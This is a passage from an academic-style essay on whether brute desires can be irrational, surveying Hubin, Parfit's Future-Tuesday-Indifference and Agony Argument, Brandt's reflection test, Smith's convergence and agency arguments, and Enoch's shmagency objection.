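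Suppose the plain counter wants to count an uncut meadow across town with a strength of 100, and the lawn at the end of his road with a strength of 40. Only the ratio between these numbers matters. He has time for one of them today. The lawn is certain to be there if he walks to it. He can reach the meadow only by bus, and he thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that nobody has mown it. His desire to take the bus should have a strength of 0.3 × 100 = 30, and his desire to walk a strength of 1 × 40 = 40, so he should prefer to walk. He then hears that the mower has broken down, and his confidence that the meadow is uncut rises to 80 per cent. His desire to take the bus should rise to 80. If he still prefers to walk, and nothing else has changed, he is incoherent, even though he was never rationally required to care about grass.

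If the bus also passes a bakery, and his desire to visit it has a strength of 15, it seems he should add this to the total. At the original 30 per cent, that would give the bus 45 and make it the better choice. But adding is not always right, since a person may like each of two flavours and dislike them together. Gregory leaves open how desires for the same means combine.

He also leaves open how to treat risk. If the chance of an uncut meadow is 50 per cent and we ignore the bakery, the simple rule gives the bus a score of 50 and the walk 40. But the bus might take the counter to a mown field and leave him with an empty afternoon, and he may be cautious. Lara Buchak, in *Risk and Rationality* (2013), argues that a rational person may give extra weight to the worse outcomes, for example by squaring the probability of the better one. The bus then scores 0.25 × 100 = 25, and he should prefer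 to walk. If Buchak is right, two people with the same ends and beliefs can rationally want the means to different degrees, because what is rational for each of them also depends on their attitude to risk.

If Gregory adopts the simple rule, he cannot reply to Broome that a hungry person's desire for death would be faint in itself. Death is certain to end hunger, so the rule makes the desire for death exactly as strong as the desire to be rid of hunger, which need not be weak. Gregory can still reply that the person's reasons for living, and all the other desires that death would frustrate, far outweigh the desire for death.

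### Whether coherence is a separate demand

Kolodny, Benjamin Kiesewetter and Errol Lord accept that incoherent people are irrational, but doubt that there are any separate requirements of coherence. On Kiesewetter and Lord's version of this view, a combination of attitudes is incoherent when it guarantees that the person is failing to respond to some decisive reason. For example, nobody's evidence could support both a belief and its negation, so anyone who holds both must have at least one belief that he has decisive reason not to hold. The rule against contradictory beliefs would then add nothing to the rule that one should follow one's evidence.

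Fink replies with the case of a man who intends to recover from a trauma and also intends not to smoke. His reasons permit both intentions. He also has good evidence that he cannot recover without smoking, and he believes it. He is incoherent because he fails to intend something he thinks is necessary for his end, yet he has no decisive reason against any one of his attitudes.

In reply, the sceptics Kolodny and Lord suggest that adopting an end can change a person's reasons for taking the means, though this is itself disputed. Kiesewetter, another sceptic, points out that people who hold on to intentions they will not carry out tend to waste time and money, so they usually have a reason to drop either the end or their resistance to the means.

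Kiesewetter's answer works less well for desires than for intentions. Suppose that the plain counter wants, for no reason, a meadow in another country to stay unmown. He will never see it and can do nothing about it. He then hears that the local council is about to vote on mowing it, and he realises that a vote against would keep it unmown. If he is indifferent to the result, his indifference wastes nothing, and he may have no reason to care about the meadow anyway. Anyone who still finds him incoherent has some evidence for a separate requirement. A sceptic can call him odd rather than irrational, but then it is unclear why the same should not be true of other people who do not want the means to their ends. According to *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, philosophers who accept requirements of coherence seldom deny that one of them is instrumental.

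Even if the requirements exist, people may have no reason to satisfy them. People normally form beliefs because of evidence, and it would be strange to form one just to make one's beliefs coherent. *Structural rationality and the separateness of requirements* (2026) grants that coherence may have no normative significance in isolation, but argues that it may matter as part of a larger picture that includes justification and responsiveness to evidence.

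### The standard and the end

If there is a separate requirement of coherence, as the sceptics deny, a brute desire can set a standard for an agent's other attitudes. The plain counter's desire for the meadow then determines how he should feel about buses, mowers and timetables, although he wants the meadow for no reason. If the sceptics are right, the desire can do this only when some reason accompanies it, such as the enjoyment he would miss or the afternoon he would waste. The vote example suggests that there is a separate requirement, but a sceptic who is willing to call the man merely odd can resist this conclusion.

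Setting a standard in this way does not show that the end is worth having. If the counter's desire for the meadow fell from 100 to 50, the desires he ought to have about buses would halve, and he would be just as coherent as before. If it disappeared, he would be coherent in not caring about the bus at all. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a woman whose abusive partner manipulates her into doing things that hurt and degrade her. Doing them may be a very good way to satisfy her strong desire to please him. The natural criticism is that she should have other desires, and we cannot express that criticism by assessing only how well her actions serve the desires she has.

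Gregory thinks this division could settle part of an old dispute over whether all reasons for action depend on the agent's desires. Philosophers who hold that they do may have mistaken a truth about coherence for a truth about reasons.

A person can satisfy a wide-scope requirement by dropping the end, but brute desires are often very hard to drop. Suppose the man who wants to harm his wife cannot drop that desire or stop believing that the lie would harm her. He can then become coherent only by wanting to tell the lie. Kieran Setiya argues that if everyone has a reason to be coherent, and reasons for an end are also reasons for the necessary means to it, this man has a reason to want to lie. Michael Bratman replies that the reason to be coherent lapses when someone is unable to change the attitudes concerned. Broome rejects the principle about necessary means. Darwall avoids the problem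 more simply by separating coherence from reasons. On his view, the man may remain incoherent for as long as the desire lasts and still have no reason to want to lie.

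## Can a brute desire be irrational because of its object?

The plain counter's beliefs, intentions and desires all fit together, so a critic cannot fault him for incoherence. Anyone who still thinks him irrational has to object to what he wants. Hubin argues that no such objection can succeed, though his thesis is narrower than the saying that there is no arguing about tastes.

### What Hubin denies

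Hubin asks, "Can a logically satisfiable basic desire be rationally impotent?" An impotent desire does nothing to make acting on it rational, whereas a weak desire can still do a little. If the plain counter's house catches fire, he should leave the lawn, but on Hubin's view his wish to finish the row still counts slightly in favour of staying.

Hubin leaves aside desires that are logically impossible to satisfy. Suppose a mathematician wants to prove a conjecture that, unknown to anyone, has no proof. Given her beliefs, it is rational for her to try. An adviser who knew there was no proof would see that nothing she could do was a means to her end, so by the adviser's standard the desire gives her no reason to do anything. Hubin accepts this but thinks it is beside the point. People who call desires irrational have in mind someone like Hume's man, who would rather see the world destroyed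 than have his finger scratched, and the problem with his preference is not that it is impossible to satisfy.

Hubin answers no to his own question. He grants that some desires are worth losing, like the viewer's desire to watch the late show, and that others are worth gaining. He borrows John Stuart Mill's thought that people who care above all about their own happiness would do better to care about other things. Perhaps such a person should become passionate about gardening, but on Hubin's view a passion she lacks gives her no reason to weed. The viewer's craving does give him a reason to watch, even though it is worth losing.

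He qualifies this in two ways. He leaves open whether a desire could be "rationally enfeebled", so that it supported an action less than its strength would suggest. He also suggests that "intrinsic valuing" would be more accurate than "desire", since a fleeting wish that none of a person's values supports may give no reason. This makes the joyless counter hard to classify. His desire is steady enough that he goes out every day, but he hardly seems to value counting, since he sees nothing good in it and takes no pleasure in it.

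Richard Brandt, one of Hubin's opponents, tests a desire by asking whether it would survive a vivid grasp of the facts. Richard Norman and Derek Parfit instead object to what is desired.

### A saucer of mud

Norman borrows Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a person who wants a saucer of mud. He finds the desire unintelligible if the person wants just a saucer of mud. It becomes intelligible if we can see it as, for example, a wish to enjoy the smell or to feel that one possesses something. Norman uses the term "desirability characterization" for a description that brings out what is attractive about a thing. He treats unintelligible wants as irrational, and concludes that "I want it" is not always enough to give someone an ultimate reason for acting.

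Hubin imagines a woman called Scarlet who wants the saucer of mud, and describes several ways we might fail to understand her. We may not know exactly what she wants. If she thinks that owning mud confers honour, she wants to own some but need not hold it, whereas if she thinks that holding mud protects her from poltergeists, she need not own it. Asking what the mud is for would help, but she could also just tell us that she wants to keep this saucer with her always. We may not know how she came to want it, but we understand many beliefs without knowing what caused them. Or we may fail to sympathise. If Scarlet explained that the mud came from Tara and reminded her of her land, we would see what part it played in her life. Hubin grants that we do not fully understand her without some such explanation, but he sees no reason why our puzzlement should affect what it is rational for her to do.

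He seems right about this, since people can sympathise with irrational behaviour and fail to sympathise with desires that are not irrational. Most of us understand the reluctant counter when he slips out to the grass after deciding to stop, though he is incoherent. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, gives an example of the opposite case, people who cannot bear the sound of squeaking chalk but do not mind other squeaks of nearly the same pitch. Their aversion may baffle anyone who lacks it, but Parfit does not think it irrational.

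Norman might mean only that Scarlet has no further reason for wanting the mud. Hubin replies that nobody has a further reason for wanting to avoid pain either. Human physiology explains why nearly everyone wants to avoid pain and hardly anyone wants mud, but explaining a desire does not justify it. If the lack of a further reason made a desire irrational, every brute desire would be irrational.

This reply overlooks part of Norman's claim. He thinks that some descriptions of a thing make further reasons for wanting it unnecessary, so he does not require every want to have another reason behind it. "It would stop the pain" is plausibly one such description, and "it is a saucer of mud" is not. On his view, the fact that the thing fits the description gives the reason, and he accepts that the notion of wanting "can be allowed to fall out altogether". The notion of intelligibility can be dropped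 too, because the complaint is now about the mud and not about whether anyone understands Scarlet. But Norman then needs to explain which features of things give people reasons to want them.

### Reasons in the object

Parfit begins to develop an account in *Rationality and Reasons*. He calls a reason for having a desire object-given if a fact about the thing desired provides it. Someone may have an object-given reason to want a thing for its own sake or for its effects. Parfit calls a desire supported by reason if she has such reasons to have it, and contrary to reason if she has such reasons not to have it. Suppose a millionaire paid Scarlet to want mud. The money might make it worthwhile for her to cultivate the desire, but it would not give her an object-given reason, because the payment is not a fact about mud.

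This account does not require reasons to depend on a special property of goodness. If one ordeal would be more painful than another, that is already a reason to prefer the other. Parfit is inclined to think that calling the more painful ordeal "worse" adds no further reason, and is just a short way of saying that it has some feature that gives a reason like this. But he insists that truths about reasons are irreducibly normative, so no fact about what people want or would choose could be such a truth. He and his opponents often agree on practical questions, because people mostly want things worth having. He thinks their deepest disagreement is about reasons for desires. He argues that if all practical reasons come from desires, nobody can have an underived reason to want anything.

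In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit calls it irrational to want something that is in no respect worth wanting, and even more irrational to want something worth avoiding. But he is reluctant to call particular desires irrational. He takes from Thomas Nagel the example of someone who wants there to be parsley on the moon because he likes the idea, and calls this desire an excellent whim. He also considers people at the edge of a precipice who feel an urge to jump although they have no wish to die. If they want to soar through the air, Parfit thinks they want something worth wanting, and only an urge to jump without any thought of soaring may be irrational. He exempts the desires involved in physical pleasures and pains altogether, so on his view neither loving nor hating cold showers is irrational.

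If Scarlet is miserable without her mud, Hubin and Parfit can agree that she has a reason to get some, since Parfit allows that the distress of going without it can give her a reason even when the desire does not. They disagree about whether she has a reason if she wants the mud but would not be distressed without it.

### The man who ignores Tuesdays

Parfit admits that few actual desires may be irrational in his sense, and his clearest examples involve invented people. The best known is a man who cares greatly, and equally, about the quality of his experiences in every part of his future, except that he never cares about pains or pleasures on a future Tuesday. Once a Tuesday arrives, he minds pain that day as much as anyone. On Sunday he would choose a very painful operation on Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. He knows that the Tuesday operation would hurt more, that he will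 be the one who suffers, and that Tuesday is only a name in a conventional calendar. Parfit calls this pattern of concern Future-Tuesday-Indifference.

1. The man would rather suffer agony on a Tuesday than mild pain on another day, and only the day of the week makes the difference.
2. The fact that a pain will fall on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it, so the line he draws is arbitrary.
3. It is irrational to prefer the worse of two pains for no reason.
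4. So the man's preference is irrational, even though it involves no false belief.
5. His preference does not derive from any other desire, so brute desires can be irrational.

Parfit also offers cases closer to ordinary life for anyone who thinks the man is too bizarre to learn from. Many people care more about pain in the near future than about pain further off. Parfit imagines someone who instead cares equally about everything in the next twelve months and half as much about everything after that. He would choose three weeks of pain thirteen months from now over two weeks of pain eleven months from now, because he counts the three weeks as only one and a half. Another man Parfit imagines gives generously to victims of fire and flood who live within a mile of his home, but nothing to those a mile and a quarter away. Parfit thinks both men are irrational because how much they care depends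 on when or where the suffering happens, which makes no difference to the suffering itself.

Arbitrariness alone cannot make the preference irrational, however. Suppose that a man eats marmalade on Tuesdays and jam on other days, enjoys them equally, and has no reason for the arrangement. His distinction between days is as arbitrary as that of Parfit's man, but nobody would think him irrational. He loses nothing by eating marmalade, whereas Parfit's man will be in agony during his operation on Tuesday. So when Parfit writes that the man prefers the worse pain "for no reason", he has to mean that the man ignores a reason against the preference, not just that the preference is unreasoned, which is true of every brute desire.

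Parfit's altruist raises a similar doubt. Parfit says that someone with no concern for others would be deplorable but perhaps not irrational. If so, the altruist could escape the charge of irrationality by ceasing to care about his neighbours, but it would be strange if that made him more reasonable. Chappell (2021), in *Parfit's Ethics*, plausibly says that if the Tuesday man similarly became indifferent to agony on every day of the week, he would be consistent but would have made his mistake worse.

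### Hubin on arbitrary lines

Hubin first objects that Parfit has changed the subject from whether a desire can be irrational to whether a pattern of concern can be. Indifference to future Tuesdays is such a pattern, and perhaps a pattern is just a set of desires of various strengths. If so, no single desire in the set need be irrational. The man's desire to avoid pain on Wednesday is ordinary, and he is odd because he lacks a similar desire about future Tuesdays. Chappell agrees that the example may show only that certain combinations of desires are irrational. A philosopher who thinks that all reasons come from desires could accept a rule against treating like pains differently and still hold that any desire would be rational if combined with the right other desires.

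Hubin does not rely on this complaint, since he assumes that someone with his view would want to protect patterns of concern as well. His main reply is that something can be arbitrary only from some point of view. It may be arbitrary from the moral point of view that a pain is mine and not yours, but it matters a great deal from the point of view of my own interests. So Parfit would have to show that indifference to Tuesdays is arbitrary from a point of view that reason requires everyone to take up, and Hubin thinks Parfit has not shown this. Even if the indifference looked arbitrary from every point of view except the man's own, reason might not require him to take up any of the others.

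Hubin also thinks that nobody could give the reasons Parfit asks the man for. If the man could justify his indifference, perhaps by explaining that Tuesdays were special, it would derive from that belief and would no longer be brute. Hubin says we should make sure that we can give reasons for our own brute desires before we demand the man's.

One answer to this challenge appeals to object-given reasons. An ordinary person can explain why she wants to avoid agony on Tuesday by saying what agony is like, without mentioning any further desire. The Tuesday man also knows what agony is like, but he can cite nothing about the pain that would count in favour of choosing it. Hubin will say that this assumes what Parfit needs to prove, and he calls Parfit's remark about things not worth desiring a "bald assertion". He accepts that some things are intrinsically desirable by moral, aesthetic or prudential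 standards. But it is easy to construct a standard that condemns any given set of desires, and almost as easy to construct one that approves it, so he asks why reason should require us to use a particular one.

### Street's eccentric

Hubin tries to show that the man might not be irrational even if he is as strange as he sounds. Sharon Street, in "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009), instead asks what he would actually be like. Her subtitle refers to "ideally coherent eccentrics", people whose values are bizarre but whose attitudes fit together perfectly. Chappell's blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) describes her treatment of the case.

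In one version of the story, the man's preferences change at midnight. On Monday he is calm about Tuesday's operation, and on Tuesday morning he telephones the hospital to cancel it. His earlier selves arrange for his Tuesday self to suffer so that his later selves can avoid some lesser pain, and his Tuesday self tries to undo the arrangement, almost as if a different agent took over his body once a week. This version is closest to Parfit's text, in which the man cares about pain in the normal way throughout every Tuesday. But anyone who finds it disturbing may be reacting to the conflict between the man's selves, or to the thought that the earlier ones are mistreating someone, rather than to his preference about pain.

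Street's other version removes the conflict. Her character, whom Chappell calls Indy, does not mind pain on Tuesdays even while he is feeling it. An odd evolutionary history has made him periodically detached from pain, much as a Buddhist monk might distance himself from the heat of coals, and these periods happen to coincide with Tuesdays. He anticipates and remembers Tuesday's pain with the same detachment. Street argues that once we imagine him in this much detail, he is no longer so obviously irrational.

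Chappell replies that Indy is no longer indifferent to Tuesdays as such. If his captors kept him in a dungeon without a calendar, he might notice one morning that pain had stopped bothering him and infer that it was Tuesday. He experiences pain differently on Tuesdays, and his preferences may be based on that difference. He could have the sensible preference to be in pain when it will not make him suffer.

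To test this, Chappell imagines offering Indy a choice. A machine can make him suffer intensely on Tuesday, after brainwashing him into believing it is Wednesday so that he cannot detach himself, or make him suffer moderately on Wednesday. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all, and his detachment had hidden this. If he chooses Tuesday, his detachment no longer makes sense of the choice, and Chappell thinks he looks as irrational as ever.

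A defender of Street could accept that the man chooses Tuesday and point out that he is still coherent. Chappell calls the man irrational but says this verdict rests on intuition, and perhaps the intuition reflects only the same lack of sympathy we feel for Scarlet's interest in mud. But the cases differ somewhat, because we cannot tell what appeals to Scarlet about mud, whereas we and the man on the machine both know very well what his choice will put him through.

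### Agony, mud and grass

If the Tuesday example shows only that certain desires do not belong together, Parfit's side needs a case in which a single desire is at fault. Parfit describes a person who simply wants to suffer great pain at some future time. The person is not a masochist, would not enjoy the pain or feel less guilty for it, and knows that he will desperately want it to stop. Hubin's thesis implies that this desire gives him some reason to bring about his own agony, even if other desires heavily outweigh it. Many readers will find this implication harder to believe than any of Hubin's claims about mud.

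In his later work Parfit generalised the point into what Chappell calls the Agony Argument. Everyone has a reason to want to avoid future agony and a reason to try to avoid it. But if all reasons came from the agent's desires, someone who did not care about his future agony might have no reason to try to avoid it, and nobody would have a reason to want to avoid it. So not all reasons come from desires.

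David Sobel offers a partial defence. He suggests that people who base reasons on desires could adopt a principle that reasons transfer backwards in time, so that if I will later have a reason to get something, I have a reason now to make it easier to get. This handles Parfit's original Tuesday man, who will want the pain to stop when Tuesday comes and so already has a reason on Sunday to choose the milder operation. It works less well for the man on the machine. He will want the pain to stop only because he falsely believes that it is Wednesday, and if desires that depend on false beliefs are discounted, there might be no reason to transfer. Chappell also points out that Sobel's principle concerns reasons for acting and does not supply a reason to *want* to avoid agony. Nor does the principle distinguish between later desires by their objects, so an equally strong desire to be in agony,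 or to count blades of grass like a robot, would matter just as much as the desire to be free of pain.

Hubin also suggests that, even if some true standard of desirability existed, a brute desire that failed to match it would be better described as mistaken than as irrational. A mistaken belief does not reflect badly on the believer if the evidence misled him. Hubin concedes that this may be partly a dispute about words, because Parfit uses "irrational" to mean only "open to rational criticism". But the comparison with belief does not excuse the man who wants to suffer. A mistaken belief is excusable when the believer lacks some relevant fact, and this man knows exactly how the pain will feel. If its painfulness is a reason against wanting it, he has no excuse for ignoring that reason. Hubin also concedes that anyone who thinks desires can be mistaken in this way will naturally deny that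 mistaken desires give reasons, so calling the desire mistaken does not preserve its power to justify actions.

The disputed premise is that the painfulness of a pain gives everyone a reason to avoid it, whatever they care about. Parfit cannot derive this from anything more basic, because he thinks that nobody can explain what a reason is in other terms. Hubin says that his view is plausible at the outset and that critics must therefore produce a theory that conflicts with it. But his view also starts from an underived claim, that wanting something counts in favour of getting it. Hubin can no more explain why wanting mud gives Scarlet a reason to fetch some than Parfit can explain why agony gives someone a reason to avoid it. Of the two claims, the one about agony seems harder to give up.

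Accepting the Agony Argument would not show that the joyless counter is irrational. The person who wants to suffer wants something he has strong reason to avoid, but there is no comparable reason to avoid counting grass. The joyless counter, unlike the plain counter, can't point to any enjoyment, but to call him irrational a critic has to rely on Parfit's other principle, that it is irrational to want what is in no respect worth wanting. The Agony Argument lends that principle little support, because having no reason to want a thing is different from having a reason not to want it. Parfit calls the wish for parsley in the sea a poor whim without calling it irrational, and the desire to count grass joylessly may be another poor whim, even if it recurs every morning.

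## Can a brute desire fail the test of reflection?

Parfit holds that it is irrational to want what is in no respect worth wanting. This principle needs a standard of what is worth wanting, and Hubin asks why reason should require anyone to accept one. Richard Brandt and Michael Smith tried to do without such a standard by asking what would happen to a desire if the person who had it thought hard enough about it.

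### Brandt's test

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Brandt proposed that a desire is irrational if it would not survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly pictures the relevant facts available to her, as vividly as possible and at a suitable time. Nobody tells her what is worth wanting, and Brandt describes the process as "value-free reflection" (quoted in Adrian Piper, *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*). In an example from Hubin, someone's desire for children would be irrational if it would disappear once she had pictured the dirty nappies, sleepless nights and endless squabbles often enough.

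The test applies to brute desires as well as derived ones. The plain counter might picture years of damp afternoons, and all the mathematics he could have done instead, and still want to count. Brandt would then call his desire rational. The joyless counter's desire might or might not fade after a week of this treatment. So we can use Brandt's test only to assess particular people's desires, by putting those people through the therapy, and not to decide whether wanting to count grass is irrational in general.

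Brandt calls an action rational "to a first approximation" if the person would have done it, given her actual desires, had her beliefs been as good as possible. He calls it fully rational if her desires would also survive the therapy. Hubin does not object to the first kind of assessment, but he denies that a desire stops giving someone a reason just because therapy would remove it.

One of Hubin's examples can be explained without mentioning what therapy would do to the agent, though it seems at first to support Brandt. A friend who knows little about finance wants to buy shares in Megamotors because she thinks they will make her money. Hubin knows that the price is about to crash. If she knew this too, she would lose her desire to buy, and she clearly ought not to buy. She wants the shares only to make money, and buying them would lose her money, which is enough to explain why she ought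 not to buy them.

Hubin then looks for desires that therapy would destroy for some other reason. A man wants tripe for dinner, but he would lose his appetite if he kept vividly picturing where tripe comes from. A woman wants to spend her life with someone, but she would stop wanting to if she knew every thought that person had ever had. Hubin sees no reason for the man to order something else, or for the woman to leave when she knows she will never learn these thoughts. Their desires would disappear because he is squeamish and she is insecure, and these are not faults in the desires.

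Hubin concludes that a desire's rationality depends on whether it *should* perish in the face of the facts, not whether it *would*. The investor's desire should perish because the shares will not get her what she wants. But if picturing the facts set off an electrochemical change in someone's brain that destroyed her capacity to desire anything, nobody would conclude that all her desires had been irrational.

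A defender of Brandt could set such accidents aside by counting only the changes that come from understanding the facts. But the man who loses his taste for tripe does understand where it comes from. To set his case aside too, the defender would have to say that the origin of tripe is no reason not to eat it, which relies on the kind of standard that Brandt hoped to avoid.

Therapy might also create desires. Suppose it would give the man an aversion to tripe. Hubin thinks this gives him no reason to avoid tripe tonight, while he still likes it. A more persuasive example is a woman who would come to want to skydive if she vividly appreciated how much she would enjoy it. She seems to have a reason to skydive, but Hubin attributes that reason to her existing desire for pleasure. She would have the same reason even if some quirk of her brain prevented the therapy from producing the new desire.

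Brandt knew that people might ask why they should care whether their desires pass his test. He answered that people in fact prefer desires that pass, because desires that fail make them uneasy and tend to make them less happy. He conceded that this would not move anyone who was uninterested in happiness or in avoiding the unease. Hubin can accept this answer because it appeals only to desires that most people already have.

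R. M. Hare met a similar difficulty when he relied on vivid imagination to settle moral disagreements. Smith (2025), in *The Ethics of Agency*, explains that Hare asked people to imagine being each person whom an action would affect. Hare expected many of them to come to prefer whatever best satisfied everyone's preferences, but he admitted that some would not. He called some of these people fanatics and others amoralists, and he did not think the amoralists were irrational. Facts and imagination change people differently depending on what they are like to begin with, so neither Brandt nor Hare could show that everyone who reflected would end up with the same preferences.

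### Smith's convergence test

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith proposed that whatever we would desire if we were fully rational is desirable. He wanted to explain how morality could give everyone reasons, whatever they wanted, without appealing to the irreducibly normative truths that Parfit believes in. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), he looks back at this proposal and at what it required of intrinsic desires.

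A person's intrinsic desires had to be suitably general and form a set that was as coherent and unified as possible. Suppose a woman wants the child next door not to go hungry, and separately wants the same for the child across the road, but doesn't care about a child two streets away. A desire that no child should go hungry would be more general and make better sense of the two desires she already has. People revise their moral principles in much the same way, adjusting principles and particular judgements until they fit together in what philosophers call reflective equilibrium.

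Parfit criticised the idea that intrinsic desires are under this kind of pressure. Smith replies that Parfit has shown at most that some intrinsic desires are exempt. The desire to count blades of grass looks like a good candidate for an exemption, since it is hard to see why someone who wants only to count grass would be more rational if he also wanted to count leaves.

Smith recognised that people can want very different things without failing in generality, coherence or unity. If those were the only requirements, what was desirable would depend on what each person happened to want at the start. So he added a requirement of convergence, on which every possible reasoner whose beliefs and desires were immune to reasoned criticism would have to share the same intrinsic desires. If all actual people wanted only that the world contain as much pleasure as possible, their agreement would be accidental,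 and other possible beings might agree just as firmly on something else.

Smith expected argument to bring about this convergence. He held that a rational person's desires follow her beliefs about what is desirable. If she comes to believe through argument that a stranger's pain matters as much as a friend's, coherence requires her either to care about both equally or to give up the belief. As people reasoned better, their beliefs about what is desirable would converge, and so would their desires. If no such convergence would occur, nothing would be desirable and nobody would have normative reasons.

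Under the test, the plain counter could have a reason to count grass even if not every ideal reasoner wanted to count it. Outside morality, Smith expected their shared desires to be variations on a desire to satisfy whatever intrinsic desires one happens to have, so everyone could agree that a man who wants to count has a reason to count.

But it is not obvious what this agreement would consist in. Nathan Howard (2024), in *Convergence and the Agent's Point of View*, points out that two runners who each want to win the same race do not want the same thing, since only one can win. He suggests that ideal reasoners could converge on aims described from the agent's own point of view, such as winning the race oneself. This would make convergence compatible with personal aims, but Smith still had to show that ideal reasoners would converge.

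### Shinger and Shcanlon

Smith now thinks he failed to show this. He explains why with two excellent but imaginary philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, whose names and views recall Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Each carefully considers the other's premises and rejects them on grounds he finds satisfying. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, who cares about producing the most good overall, and Shcanlon a contractualist, who cares about acting on principles nobody could reasonably reject. Each man's desires fit his beliefs, and neither thinks the other is as good a judge as he is.

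If both are ideal reasoners, then ideal reasoners do not converge. Smith therefore needed to say that at least one of them has started from premises that lack credibility. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath had already pressed this difficulty, since a person who begins with bad premises can bring all his views into equilibrium and still end up with bad conclusions. But Smith could not say which premises were credible without arguing in a circle:

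1. To show that anything is desirable, he had to show that ideal reasoners would converge on certain desires.
2. To show that, he had to say which reasoners are ideal, and so which premises are credible.
3. The obvious answer is that credible premises are those that lead people to know what is desirable.
4. On his theory, however, what is desirable is whatever ideal reasoners would converge on, so this answer assumes what he was trying to show.

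In 1994 Smith said that the reasoners with bad premises were guilty of group-think or intellectual arrogance. But if Shcanlon calls Shinger arrogant for insisting on a premise that nearly everyone rejects, Shinger can reply that everyone else is guilty of group-think. Smith concedes that he never managed to define either fault without presupposing which conclusions ideal reasoners would reach.

The circularity shows only that Smith had given no independent reason to expect ideal reasoners to agree, not that they would disagree. He still calls his attempt to show that anything is desirable a failure, and says it is no surprise that some readers of the book conclude that nothing is morally desirable. His difficulty is close to Brandt's. Brandt had to accept irrelevant changes of desire because he described a process of reflection without saying what makes a change a good one. Smith required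 the reflection to be good, but could not say what made it good without assuming its result.

### An argument from what agents are

Smith now begins with agency instead of with anyone's moral views. He borrows Judith Jarvis Thomson's idea that some kinds of thing have a built-in standard for what counts as a good one. A parasite, for example, gets its nourishment from a host at the host's expense, so we can rank parasites by how well they do this without approving of any of them. Smith thinks the same is true of agents. An agent has intrinsic desires and beliefs about how to satisfy them, and acts on both. Kangaroos and great white sharks are agents in this sense, although Smith thinks that only agents who can understand that they are open to criticism have normative reasons.

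An ideal agent does what she has most normative reason to do, and does so robustly, meaning that she would still have done it if things had gone somewhat differently. Every theory of reasons has its own picture of an ideal agent, and Smith compares theories by comparing these pictures. One theory is better than another, other things being equal, if it explains at least as much with fewer assumptions, or if its ideal agents are more robust.

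On the Humean theory, each person has an ideal counterpart who starts from the person's own intrinsic desires, makes them general and coherent, and knows how to satisfy them. A person's reasons depend on what this counterpart would want her to do. Smith argues that even a Humean should accept that ideal agents have self-control. For example, an agent might pinch himself whenever he noticed that he did not most want to do what he had most reason to do, and the pain might change what he most wanted.

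Suppose that the plain counter is an ideal agent of this Humean kind. He can count grass on Friday only if he doesn't do something on Thursday that prevents it, such as ruining his eyesight or deceiving himself about which lawns are open. He may happen not to want to do such things, but he could easily have wanted to, and then he would have stopped himself from counting later. To be robust as an agent, he needs an intrinsic desire to keep his abilities as an agent and another not to interfere with his later use of them. A Humean can imagine that he has these desires but cannot criticise him if he lacks them. Smith finds it paradoxical that someone could lack what an ideal agent needs and still be beyond criticism.

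Other people could also injure the counter, lock the park or lie to him about the mowing. A Humean ideal agent is safe only if his neighbours happen to have desires that harmonise with his, he is powerful enough to dominate them, or they cannot reach him, and any of these conditions could easily have failed to hold. Smith therefore proposes that ideal agents live among other ideal agents, who all want everyone to have the capacities of an agent and want not to interfere with anyone's use of them. If a neighbour lost his desire not to interfere, he would still have a reason not to, which he might lack on the Humean theory, and he could use self-control to act on it.

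Smith concludes that everyone has a reason to help others acquire and keep the capacities of an agent, a reason not to interfere with the use of those capacities, and, apart from that, a reason to do whatever they want. In his view, a person who lacks either the desire to help or the desire not to interfere is open to reasoned criticism, whatever else they want.

In *The Ethics of Agency*, Smith gives a stronger version of the objection, arguing that Humeans contradict themselves because they believe ideal agents can have any intrinsic desires at all and yet must have certain ones. A Humean can avoid the contradiction by denying that ideal agents must be so robust, so both versions of the argument depend on that requirement.

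### Missiles and neighbours

Michael Bukoski has argued that Smith is not entitled to the condition. A good missile does its job by blowing itself up, not by preserving itself, and it is unclear why a good agent should be different. Lindeman, in *Functional Constitutivism's Misunderstood Resources*, replies that even a missile's guidance system must last until it has done its job, and that an agent's job is never done. Lindeman thinks that realising one's intrinsic desires is less like telling a joke, which is finished at the punch line, than like spending time with friends, which has no such point of completion, because people who care about their families or their health are not trying to reach a point where they can stop.

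This suits some desires better than others. A man whose only intrinsic desire is to count every blade of grass in the park once, and who does not mind what happens to him afterwards, seems much more like the missile. Lindeman could answer that the function of an agent is to realise whatever desires he has, and that this function has no endpoint even if one man's project does. But the man might reasonably wonder why the function of agents in general should matter to him.

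Bukoski also asks why a person should stand in the same relation to other people as to her own later self. The plain counter is safer if his neighbours want not to interfere with him, but his own desire not to interfere with them protects only them. Lindeman answers that people depend on others as well as on their earlier selves. If the counter injures a neighbour, he may be injuring the person who would have driven him to hospital next year. He may be very unlikely to need this neighbour, but robustness covers everything that could have happened, so he cannot leave anyone out. Lindeman argues that only someone who wants, for its own sake, not to hinder others is sure not to damage his own future in this way, even inadvertently.

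But if every possibility counts, so does the possibility that a neighbour whom the counter helps will later attack him. Smith can exclude this by surrounding ideal agents with other ideal agents, but then much of their security comes from the agents around them rather than from their own desires. Lindeman defends the structure of Smith's argument but is not convinced that the argument succeeds.

Even if Smith's ideal agents are more robust than Humean ones, a third kind might be more robust still. Ideal agents who also wanted, for its own sake, to obey a common authority might interfere with one another even less, but few people would conclude that everyone has a reason to obey such an authority. Smith admits that he has not shown his conception to be the best, and leaves that argument for "another day".

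### Why be a good agent?

Smith's argument is a form of constitutivism, which Enoch (2011), in *Shmagency revisited*, describes as the attempt to ground norms in standards, motives or aims that are part of what it is to act or to be an agent. Enoch (2006) makes his best-known objection to such views in *Agency, shmagency*, where he imagines someone who does not care about being an agent. When told that agents must have a certain aim, this person replies that he is happy to be a "shmagent", who is very like an agent but lacks that aim. The rules of chess specify how to play chess, but they don't give you a reason to play it rather than some similar game. Enoch argues that we would likewise need a reason to be agents, and that the nature of agency cannot provide one.

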